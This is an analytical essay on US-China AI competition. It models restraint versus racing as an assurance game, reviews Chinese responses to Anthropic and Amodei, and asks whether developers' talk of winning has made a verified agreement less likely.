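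Their reply is persuasive about superintelligence, which would give its owner far more power than a list of data centers would, but less so about the years before it, when China's army would benefit from catching up. For Taiwan and other countries that fear a Chinese attack, military parity would be a real loss.

As in the dispute over the entente strategy, the choice depends heavily on how likely a race is to end in loss of control. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Someone who accepts that figure and thinks an agreement would greatly reduce the risk can tolerate some cheating and some loss of military advantage.

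The risk also depends on when a deal fails. If China cheated during a three-month pause, the United States would lose at most about half of a six-month lead. If the deal collapsed after ten years, the lead would be gone and both countries might have 100 times as much compute. A short pause would let the two countries test the inspections while a failure would still do relatively little harm.

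## How talk of winning could make an agreement less likely

Every proposal for verified limits assumes that Washington and Beijing would each rather make a deal than try to win. If either government thinks winning is worth more than a deal, or that its rival will race whatever happens, good inspections may not be enough. Americans who say that the United States must win can influence both beliefs, at home and in China.

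### A game with two governments

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to restrain AI development or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are illustrative. Higher is better, and the American result comes first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 10, 10 | −6, 6 |
| **United States races** | 6, −6 | 0, 0 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. But a country that holds back while its rival races does worst, so a president who wants the deal may still race out of fear. If the president thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 6*p*, so holding back is the better choice only if *p* is above 0.6. A president who puts the chance at 50% will race. If a Chinese leader reasons the same way, both countries get 0 when they could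 have had 10. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because the players share an interest but lack trust.

Verification reduces the trust they need. If inspectors discovered early that China was racing, the United States could resume before it fell far behind, and might lose 2 instead of 6. Restraint would then be the better choice whenever *p* was above one third.

If winning alone is worth more than 10, the president should race even when certain that China will hold back. Reducing the losses from being cheated would not change this. This version is the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement could still work, but only if penalties or very fast detection made cheating worth less than 10.

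More generally, let *W* be the value of winning alone and *L* the loss from being the only one to hold back. If *W* is below 10, holding back is the better choice when *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + 10 − *W*). The next table changes one belief at a time.

| Belief | Chance of the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 60% |
| Verification cuts the loss from 6 to 2 | 33% |
| Holding back alone costs 12 | 75% |
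| Winning alone is worth 9 | 86% |
| Winning alone is worth 11 | No chance is high enough |
| A race between both is worth −4 to each | 33% |

Speeches can change how likely each country thinks the other is to hold back, and how much each thinks is at stake in winning or losing, though they cannot make inspections work. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the Chinese won't pause," he was telling Americans that there was almost no chance of Chinese restraint. Chinese officials could conclude from this that Washington would race rather than hold back. When Dario Amodei wrote that democracies might turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one, he gave American readers a reason to value winning more and Chinese readers a reason to fear losing more.

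Warnings about uncontrollable AI should make an agreement more likely, because both countries have less to gain from a race that may end in disaster. Amodei's essays contain both these warnings and talk of winning. A Chinese official who believes the talk of winning but dismisses the warnings as advertising could become more inclined to race.

The game leaves out much of what real governments can do. They can slow down partly, change course later and punish each other for cheating. They can also learn more from chip sales and military budgets than from speeches, which take almost no effort to make.

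### How much winning is worth

Some critics think winning would bring much less than advocates of dominance claim. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that countries take a long time to adopt a major new technology. Armies needed decades to benefit from electricity, and the main gains came in communications, transport and logistics. Ding also notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, so even if China's AI models equaled America's, China would not necessarily have an advantage in using them.

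Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that knowledge leaks to competitors. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and explained little about how it worked. Competitors changed direction just from seeing that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are harder to copy.

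The best argument on the other side is that if AI can rapidly build better AI, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could catch up. Arbel and Tokson expect shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this recursive self-improvement from producing such a lead. A reader of Ding's essay complained that Ding barely considered recursive self-improvement, and AI's rapid progress since then makes that gap more serious.

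Nobody knows which value of *W* is right. If winning would bring lasting dominance, Amodei is right about something important, but saying so could still make an agreement harder to reach.

### How Beijing responded

Anthropic published its paper on two scenarios for 2028 on May 14, 2026, the second day of the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and criticized Anthropic for advising Washington to slow China down instead of calling for dialogue.

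In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) was skeptical of the company's motives, even though an international pause might seem more welcome in Beijing than tighter chip controls. It noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares three days before publishing the proposal. The figures Anthropic used to show that its models were becoming dangerous could also show investors how powerful those models were.

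In his September essay, Amodei wrote that his proposed restrictions could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", and that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded by warning that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

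Chinese experts made a more specific objection. In Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang says it is contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from Chinese open models. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a shorter version republished from Global Times, quotes a Chinese expert who called Amodei's claims "hostile" and "groundless".

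State media would probably have attacked new chip restrictions however politely Amodei had proposed them, so their anger is weak evidence that his wording changed anything. Xiang's objection deserves more attention, because a Chinese official could raise it in negotiations. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised it in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. If Washington wants cooperation on safety while denying China advanced chips, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

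The most direct evidence that American language has weakened support for safety in China is a remark from the summer of 2025. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, passed on by an American, but it describes how the harm could occur, since an official in Beijing who wants limits has to persuade colleagues that Washington might accept them too.

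Some Chinese engineers feel the same pressure. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) translates a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match him at his own specialized programming within a year but saw "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build it anyway. He also wrote that he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. American developers give the same excuse, though Liu was thinking of competition among companies at least as much as among countries.

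American policy may matter more than any of this language. In July, when American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused Washington of "politicizing and weaponizing" technology and trade. Ding thinks tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation on safety, particularly if inspectors need devices built into the chips, though he accepts that the controls may be justified anyway. If he is right, softer language would not change Beijing's calculation much while the controls remained.

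### The fear of a closing window

A country that expects to lose a race might take hostile action while it still can, which would be more dangerous than refusing to negotiate. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the United States gained a lasting advantage.

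*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a similar worry among the organizers of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players take the roles of governments and AI companies. The organizers became more concerned that a trailing country would attack when its rival was about to deploy a decisive system. They also found that people playing China usually took safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States. These results depend on what the players believe about China, so they are a poor guide to what China's leaders would do.

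Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see good reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and bombing data centers in a nuclear-armed country to prevent apparently harmless research would be extremely reckless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

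The argument that democracies must lead has a problem, because a more decisive lead would be more valuable to the United States but would also give China more reason to act before it arrives. American leaders could reduce that danger by stating what they would not do with a lead, such as trying to overthrow the Chinese government or disable its nuclear deterrent. Beijing might not believe them, but it would have even less reason to feel secure if they promised permanent superiority.

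### The race argument in Washington

On May 21, 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. The order would have created a voluntary system for the government to examine AI models before release. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, and he did not want to endanger that lead, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

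Public evidence rarely links the race argument to a decision as directly as it does to Trump's postponement of the AI executive order, though he may have had other reasons. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites some people familiar with the plans who said several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. PYMNTS (2026) noted reports that Trump's allies and technology leaders had questioned parts of the text. Trump signed an order 12 days later, and its reviews were voluntary, as in the postponed version, so the delay may have had little lasting effect.

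American companies have for years cited competition with China as an argument against regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could make Americans fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but he mainly objected that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how people used them.

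Appeals to competition with China do not always succeed. In 2025, lobbyists told Congress that a ten-year ban on state AI regulation was important in the race against China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

Talk of winning may have more influence on military policy. Arbel and Tokson report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In terms of the game, he thinks falling behind is worse than losing some control over the AI. An official who believes that will see little value in an agreement to slow down.

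The race argument can also make diplomacy look disloyal. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that race talk has reduced international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". The criticism of Sanders fits that account, although Bessent later led talks with China.

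Politicians can also use the same argument to regulate AI companies. Amodei tells them that a large American lead leaves room for safety precautions, and supporters of export controls have used fear of China to restrict what American companies may sell. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Sacks told Transformer. A bill requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese spies might pass more easily than one requiring them to slow down.

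### What the public thinks

Most Americans do not seem to accept that beating China requires fewer safety rules. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that urges the United States to compete harder with China, asked adults to choose between safety and speed. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% wanted development to go as fast as possible even with fewer rules. The question did not mention China, and the answers might have been different if it had. By October 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, despite years of advertisements about a Chinese threat.

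An experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the effect of race framing more directly. They reported it in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), based on a survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. All the participants in the experiment read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of four conditions:

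- no further argument;
- a nationalist argument that China might be gaining the upper hand;
- a warning that a race could lead to catastrophic accidents;
- an appeal to the common interests of humanity.

Participants then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages.

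The messages did little to change people's views. On average, participants weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). People who had read about the dangers of a race agreed more with cooperation than with military investment. The other groups supported both about equally.

The experiment offers some reassurance to people who fear that nationalist language turns voters against cooperation, but it has limits. A single paragraph in a survey is a much weaker influence than years of speeches and news coverage, and in 2018 few Americans had used a chatbot. All four groups had also read that a race was beginning, so the experiment compared arguments about a race without testing the effect of mentioning one. Its other finding, that many Americans want to compete and cooperate at the same time, may be more useful to negotiators.

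### Whether the race is real

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing yet. Such talk could discourage cooperation and careful debate, and it could persuade governments to start a race, which would encourage developers to neglect safety.

International relations scholars call part of this process the security dilemma. One country builds up its defenses, its rival sees a threat and does the same, and both end up less secure. Arbel and Tokson argue that a race metaphor can produce such a dilemma, because each side treats the other's investment as proof that the race is real.

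Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped write the 2018 paper, later went further, writing that the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly describes the real race as one among mostly American companies.

China's published plans give some support to this view. Its AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only as something to "explore". Transformer reports that the government has also not concentrated the country's chips in one project, which a national drive for AGI would probably require.

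But China has its own reasons to compete, some of them older than the American campaign. In 2017, its government set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which helped start American fears of losing. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often exchanges views with officials, recommends a "land-grabbing mentality" toward foreign markets, even if Chinese companies have to sell at a loss.

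Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is therefore too strong if it means that China is hardly competing, but more plausible if it is only about a state race to superintelligence. Chinese companies, like American ones, could also develop dangerous AI without a national project, and companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would keep competing with each other even if American politicians stopped talking about a race.

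The research comes from a small, overlapping group. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the best-known papers and co-wrote the study behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for their account of the race narrative. He and Heeks's wider literature review, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, also finds that the framing owes much to officials and commentators who treat AI as a security problem. These works make a good case that the rhetoric is influential and often exaggerated, but they provide much less evidence that Beijing would have accepted limits without it.

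### The missile gap

The United States has overestimated a rival's progress before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Senator Stuart Symington, who also prominently warned of a gap, got information from a friend who was an executive at Convair, which built the American Atlas missile.

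Satellite photographs ended the scare. In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate of existing Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and later evidence suggested that only about four had been ready. The United States already had dozens of missiles and went on to build 1,000 of a new type, the Minuteman. Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

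The Soviet Union built more missiles too. When the two countries agreed to freeze their numbers in 1972, the Americans had 1,054 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets about 1,600. The mistaken belief in a missile gap had contributed to the buildup on both sides, and negotiators had to set limits much higher than they could have in 1961.

American rhetoric was not the only cause. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and both countries kept building after the truth was known. Despite the scare, they agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963.

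The comparison with AI is closest on intentions. Anyone can test a public Chinese model, but outsiders cannot easily find out whether Beijing is planning a secret drive for superintelligence. In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. An official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. Like Symington's friend at Convair, Altman led an organization that stood to gain from the alarm. That alone did not make him wrong, but it meant officials needed independent evidence.

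### Whether pressure brings a rival to the table

Some supporters of a tough line expect it to help negotiations. A government that refuses a deal while it hopes to win may accept one once it expects to lose. In the game, American pressure could reduce China's gains from racing until restraint became the better choice.

During the Cold War, a military threat did not prevent an arms treaty. In 1979, the NATO allies decided to place new American missiles in Western Europe and offered the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. Soviet negotiators walked out when the first missiles arrived in 1983, but they returned in 1985. Two years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-based intermediate-range missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power by then, so the missiles were not the only reason for the treaty.

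NATO had also told the Soviets what they could do to stop the deployment. Beijing has no similar choice if Washington threatens to keep China permanently behind or imposes export controls it will never lift.

Tough language also has an advantage at home. Richard Nixon's reputation as an anticommunist protected him from accusations of weakness when he visited China in 1972. A president who has spent years promising to beat China may likewise find it easier to get an AI agreement through the Senate, where a treaty needs two thirds of the votes. This advantage depends on the president eventually wanting an agreement.

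Marina Zhang (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, points out that each act of coercion gives the other country more reason to become independent, which makes the next act less effective. According to Perry World House's *Engineering Competition*, China has been reducing its dependence on foreign technology partly to protect itself from such pressure. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University predicts that more American pressure on Chinese AI would shift the contest to open-source models used around the world. The United States could find the spread of those models harder to control than the supply of chips. Cai may be trying to discourage new sanctions, but Moonshot and other Chinese developers have already released strong open models.

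### What the timing of the 2026 talks can show

The American and Chinese governments made more diplomatic progress on AI in 2026 than in any earlier year, which is the hardest fact for critics of race rhetoric to explain. Chinese officials met Bessent six days after their foreign ministry criticized Amodei's September essay, and within another week the two governments had agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The Shenzhen summit in November also went ahead despite new American chip restrictions.

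Talk of dominance therefore does not stop Beijing from talking to Washington. Chinese officials can condemn an American executive and negotiate with the Treasury secretary in the same week. They may also care less about what a company says than about what the president is willing to offer.

The timing doesn't show whether the rhetoric helped or did harm. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to launch the talks, months before the September essay, and the hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July gave both governments a new reason to hurry. Without the promises of American dominance, Beijing might have offered more, or it might have felt less pressure and offered nothing.

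Neither country had to slow its AI development to accept the 2026 agreements, so they don't test the game either. A better test would be for the United States to offer to accept a specific, verified limit on its own companies if China accepted the same one. If China refused, Bessent would have much stronger evidence that "the Chinese won't pause."

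## Whether developers who plead the race have helped close the way out

The US government has never publicly offered China such an agreement. An American developer who says it must keep building because China will not stop is therefore assuming a refusal that China has not publicly given. Some critics say that developers made an agreement less likely by arguing for American dominance, and now use the lack of one as an excuse.

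### The charge step by step

The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer says it must build dangerous AI because its rivals will not stop.
2. An agreement might have stopped them.
3. The developer publicly argued for a course that made an agreement less likely.
4. It therefore cannot rely fully on the lack of an agreement.

The charge applies only to developers who cite the race to excuse building something they describe as dangerous. Amodei did this in September 2026, when he wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The benefits are a separate reason that the charge doesn't affect, but without rivals, the benefits alone would have to justify the danger. Microsoft's Brad Smith did not describe AI as a danger to humanity, so the charge does not apply to him.

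The way-out rule required only that an agreement have a fair chance of working and that its drawbacks be no worse than the danger.

The claim about advocacy is harder to establish, because critics have to compare the effect of what a developer said with the effect of what it could have said instead, and show that the developer could have foreseen the difference.

The conclusion depends on the familiar idea that an emergency is only a partial excuse for someone who helped cause it. The Model Penal Code, an influential 1962 American draft of criminal law, lets people plead that they broke a law to prevent a greater harm. If they caused the emergency through recklessness or negligence, they lose this defense against charges that require only recklessness or negligence, but they keep it against more serious ones. A developer could similarly be right to keep building today, because no agreement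 exists, and still deserve blame for helping to prevent one.

How much blame developers deserve depends on how much their advocacy reduced the chance of an agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement had a 20% chance without the companies' talk of dominance and a 15% chance with it. Out of 100 possible histories with the talk, 85 would end without an agreement, and the talk would be the reason in five of those, or about 6%. A developer could then truthfully say that there would probably have been no agreement anyway. But if an agreement would have averted a catastrophe, developers would still bear a lot of blame for reducing its chance by five percentage points.

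### Three different faults

The man who has been drinking and drives his friend to the hospital could be at fault in several ways. He might never have called an ambulance, he might have cut the phone line, or he might have started the fight in which his friend got hurt.

A developer fails to look for the way out if it asks its government for many things but never for talks with China. Its submissions and testimony can show whether it has asked for talks, and if it hasn't, it can quickly correct the fault by doing so.

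Developers have helped close the way out of the race only if they have made the US or Chinese government less willing to agree. Evidence of this has to come from Washington or Beijing, and there is little of it. The most direct evidence is still one Chinese conference participant's complaint about the White House's action plan, a plan that no AI company wrote.

Even without mentioning China, a developer can also help create the danger it cites. A better model, such as OpenAI's first reasoning model, may speed up a race more than essays do.

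### Critics who blame Anthropic, and Amodei's reply

Amodei believes Anthropic makes the whole industry safer through a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and so draws other companies into both races. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because he considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that a company can set an example without being in first place.

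Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* makes a similar charge against Amodei's policy on China. It argues that he is "creating the very danger he says he wishes to avoid" by stressing hostility over cooperation, because of the security dilemma. It also points out that "entente" recalls the alliances of 1914, which turned a local conflict into a world war. The article explains how the harm could happen but does not show that Amodei's words changed any decision in Beijing.

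In his November essay, Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He accepts that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but says it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that this makes those companies more interested in the practice.

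This answers Mowshowitz better than it answers Current Affairs. Few engineers choose between Anthropic and DeepSeek, and Anthropic refuses Chinese customers. Its good example therefore probably affects Chinese companies less than American ones, while the pressure to catch up with its models affects both.

### The four tests in early 2025

To separate these faults, it helps to ask whether an agreement was realistic, and whether the developer sought one and what it gave up to do so. It also helps to ask whether the developer's advocacy foreseeably made an agreement less likely, and whether it could have defended an American lead without that effect. Google DeepMind is a useful comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI because its head, Demis Hassabis, signed the 2023 warning about extinction from AI, as their heads did.

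In early 2025, an agreement to slow down was unlikely. The talks between the two governments had stopped after one round, and the new Trump administration wanted dominance in AI. Narrower agreements were more realistic, since Biden and Xi had made their promise about nuclear weapons just the previous November. Amodei also expected powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, which left little time.

**Anthropic** put most of its effort into arguing for a democratic lead. In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* that the incoming administration could win the free world "a historic advantage". In March, the company told the White House that the country "must take decisive action to maintain technological leadership", according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy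 strength to secure American AI dominance*. Amodei supported talks with China when interviewers asked him, which required no sacrifice from him.

Amodei could have foreseen how some of this would sound in Beijing. Three months before the Journal article, he had published his hope for an "eternal 1991". The Chinese Communist Party has studied the Soviet collapse for decades to avoid the same fate. A Chinese official who read the phrase could reasonably conclude that Amodei wanted the party to lose power, and that an agreement would only postpone an attempt to remove it.

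**OpenAI** did less to seek an agreement, and left talks with China out of its requests to Washington. Its advocacy also worked against limits by leading officials to see safety rules as an advantage for China. OpenAI objected to rules that bind only American companies. An agreement with China would solve that problem, so the company could have used its objection to argue for one.

**Google DeepMind** had a mixed record. On February 4, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote on Google's blog that "democracies should lead in AI development". The same day, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. But Hassabis was also publicly recommending an international research center for advanced AI, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects. This came closer to a way out of the race than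 anything Altman or Amodei was then asking Washington for, though it was only a suggestion and Google gave up nothing by making it.

### The four tests in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, an agreement was more realistic. EconoTimes notes that Xi had called in July for shared rules and technical standards. Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for his September meeting with Trump, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) describes officials discussing safeguards that Trump was rejecting in public.

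The new dialogue gave the two governments a regular place to raise the idea of slowing down. The White House described its purpose only as "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to settle than AI or chips, and that easy deals could build trust for harder ones. The two governments could therefore pursue a pacing agreement, though they probably could not finish one quickly.

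Anthropic was now openly seeking coordination with China, as the third step of Amodei's plan. It had also accepted constraints at home by letting outside evaluators work inside the company and agreeing to try a short wait before using new models for research. These measures could indirectly help an agreement, because inspectors who can check an American company for Washington have learned some of what they would need to check it for Beijing. Anthropic conceded much less on China itself. In his November essay, Amodei praised the new incident hotline in a footnote, but in the main text he called for "holding the line on export controls".

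Anthropic's advocacy still carried a foreseeable risk of making an agreement with China harder. In May, it published its case for a 12-to-24-month lead on the second day of a Trump-Xi summit, when it could easily have chosen another date. In a September essay, Amodei asked for China's cooperation while promising that pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". Stan reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony". China still agreed to the dialogue and the hotline within two weeks, so the damage may have been small.

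OpenAI had changed more, and its language was less hostile to an agreement than in 2025. It asked Washington to work on common standards with other countries, and one of its executives spoke hopefully about China. It too accepted outside evaluators. But its requests were less specific than Anthropic's, the standards it wanted would have been American-led, and in November it backed new chip restrictions.

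**Google DeepMind** endorsed Amodei's plan through Hassabis the day it appeared. Endorsing a competitor's plan counts as seeking an agreement, but Google has much less of a public record of pressing for one, so the verdict on Google is less certain.

### Defending a lead without blocking an agreement

Each of these companies could have argued for an American lead in a way that left more room for a deal. They could have proposed that the United States restrict China's access to chips but promise to ease the restrictions once China accepted limits subject to inspection, much as NATO paired its new missiles with an offer of talks in 1979. They could also have said what the lead must not be used for, such as overthrowing the Chinese government.

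Anthropic already had some of the language it needed, such as Amodei's footnote about sharing AI's scientific and medical benefits with everyone. Its paper on 2028 described America's task as "largely to avoid squandering our advantage", which sounds less threatening than a plan to isolate China until it gives up.

The more open approach carries the risk that Chinese negotiators may hold out for an easy deal if they know that Washington will lift the controls in exchange for one. Someone who wants the controls to be permanent cannot make the offer at all. But the risk seems reasonable for a developer that says it would prefer a safe agreement to a race.

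The table gives the results. Nobody has measured the actual effects, so the judgments about foreseeable effects are based on what a careful executive could have expected.

| Developer and date | Agreement a live possibility? | Sought one, and at what cost? | Advocacy foreseeably lowered the chances? | Could have defended a lead without doing so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2025 | Narrow limits, yes; a slowdown, barely | Supported talks when asked; no cost | Yes | Yes |
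| OpenAI, early 2025 | Same | No | Yes, mainly by opposing rules at home | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, early 2025 | Same | Suggested international bodies; no visible cost | Slightly | Yes |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | Yes, though Trump opposed global rules | Yes; real costs at home, little offered to China | Yes, but less than in 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | Same | Yes, through common standards; some cost at home | Slightly | Yes |
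| Google DeepMind, late 2026 | Same | Endorsed Amodei's plan; no visible cost | No clear sign | Apparently did |

### Companies are not states

Developers can fairly say that they have no power to sign a treaty. They also could not have made Trump want one.

This excuses developers for the lack of an agreement, but not for failing to ask for one. AI companies give the government detailed advice on foreign policy when they want to. In June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked a House committee for export restrictions on the weights of certain models as well as on chips (Clark, 2025). That December, Chhabra (2025) told senators that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend the American lead. He had led that administration's delegation to the only round of AI talks with China, but did not ask Congress to support another.

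A request for talks might have accomplished nothing in 2025, and a company that made one could have lost some of its influence with an administration that disliked the idea. That risk explains why an executive might have asked privately. Private requests would count in a company's favor only if it can show that it made them.

### One voice among many

One defense of the companies is that each contributed too little to matter. The United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022, before Anthropic had released a product, and American politicians would have talked about beating China without help from Amodei or Altman.

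Chinese officials seem to take what these companies say seriously. Stan observes that the commerce ministry responded to Amodei's personal essay as though it were American policy. Amodei describes AI as a technology that decides national security and the future of civilization. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher, explained in the Global Times that once people describe AI that way, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

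The defense that a company's words about China have no effect is also hard to reconcile with the race to the top, the idea that one company can improve a whole industry by example. Amodei calls the influence of such an example "very strong".

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if no single act makes a noticeable difference. By this argument, if several companies all told Washington that America must win, each shares responsibility for any harm that resulted. The argument doesn't show that they are equally responsible or that there was any harm. If Beijing responded only to chip controls and military budgets, the companies' speeches did little damage even when added together, but their lobbying for those controls would still count as a contribution.

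### A sincere fear of authoritarian AI

Amodei appears to sincerely believe that Chinese AI could threaten the world, and Anthropic gave up sales to Chinese-owned companies because of that belief. Anthropic also has a great deal to gain from winning the race, and according to Karpf it had told investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion, but people often sincerely believe things that benefit them.

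Developers who sincerely but mistakenly argued against an agreement are less to blame, but their sincerity does not make an agreement possible again. More importantly, Amodei may be right. If an agreement would have left a dictatorship free to dominate the world, it was never a reasonable alternative, and developers were not at fault for arguing against it.

Current Affairs disputes the danger by distinguishing autocratic countries from aggressive ones. It argues that repression inside China does not by itself threaten Americans, and that the United States has started more wars than China this century. The distinction is useful but does not settle the question, because a government can become more aggressive once it has a decisive weapon, and China already threatens to take Taiwan by force. The magazine's confidence that China is "far more rational and trustworthy" is also a poor basis for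 a treaty, which should work even if neither government deserves trust.

Amodei's own position is a bigger problem for this defense. Betz reports that in December 2026 Amodei said he would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. He therefore accepts that at least one kind of agreement would be better than racing. His fear of China justifies rejecting an agreement without inspections, but it does not justify making an inspected agreement harder to get. His remaining objection is that he doubts such an agreement is achievable or would last. That is a prediction about China and about inspectors, and a developer who relies on it has a duty to help test it.

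### A lead as the only route to a deal

By arguing for a lead, the companies may have made an agreement with China more likely, contrary to what their critics say. If Beijing will accept limits only when it expects to lose the race, pressure has to come before an agreement. Goldstein and Salib make a version of this case, since they would threaten China's AI development to get a deal.

Those who would threaten China to get a deal would end the threat when China signs, and they want the deal to slow both countries. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while the countries coordinate and to keep the American lead afterward. Pressure on those terms gives China much less reason to sign. The defense that pressure helps bring about a deal therefore applies only to developers who say what China could do to end the pressure, and none of the three companies said this clearly at either date.

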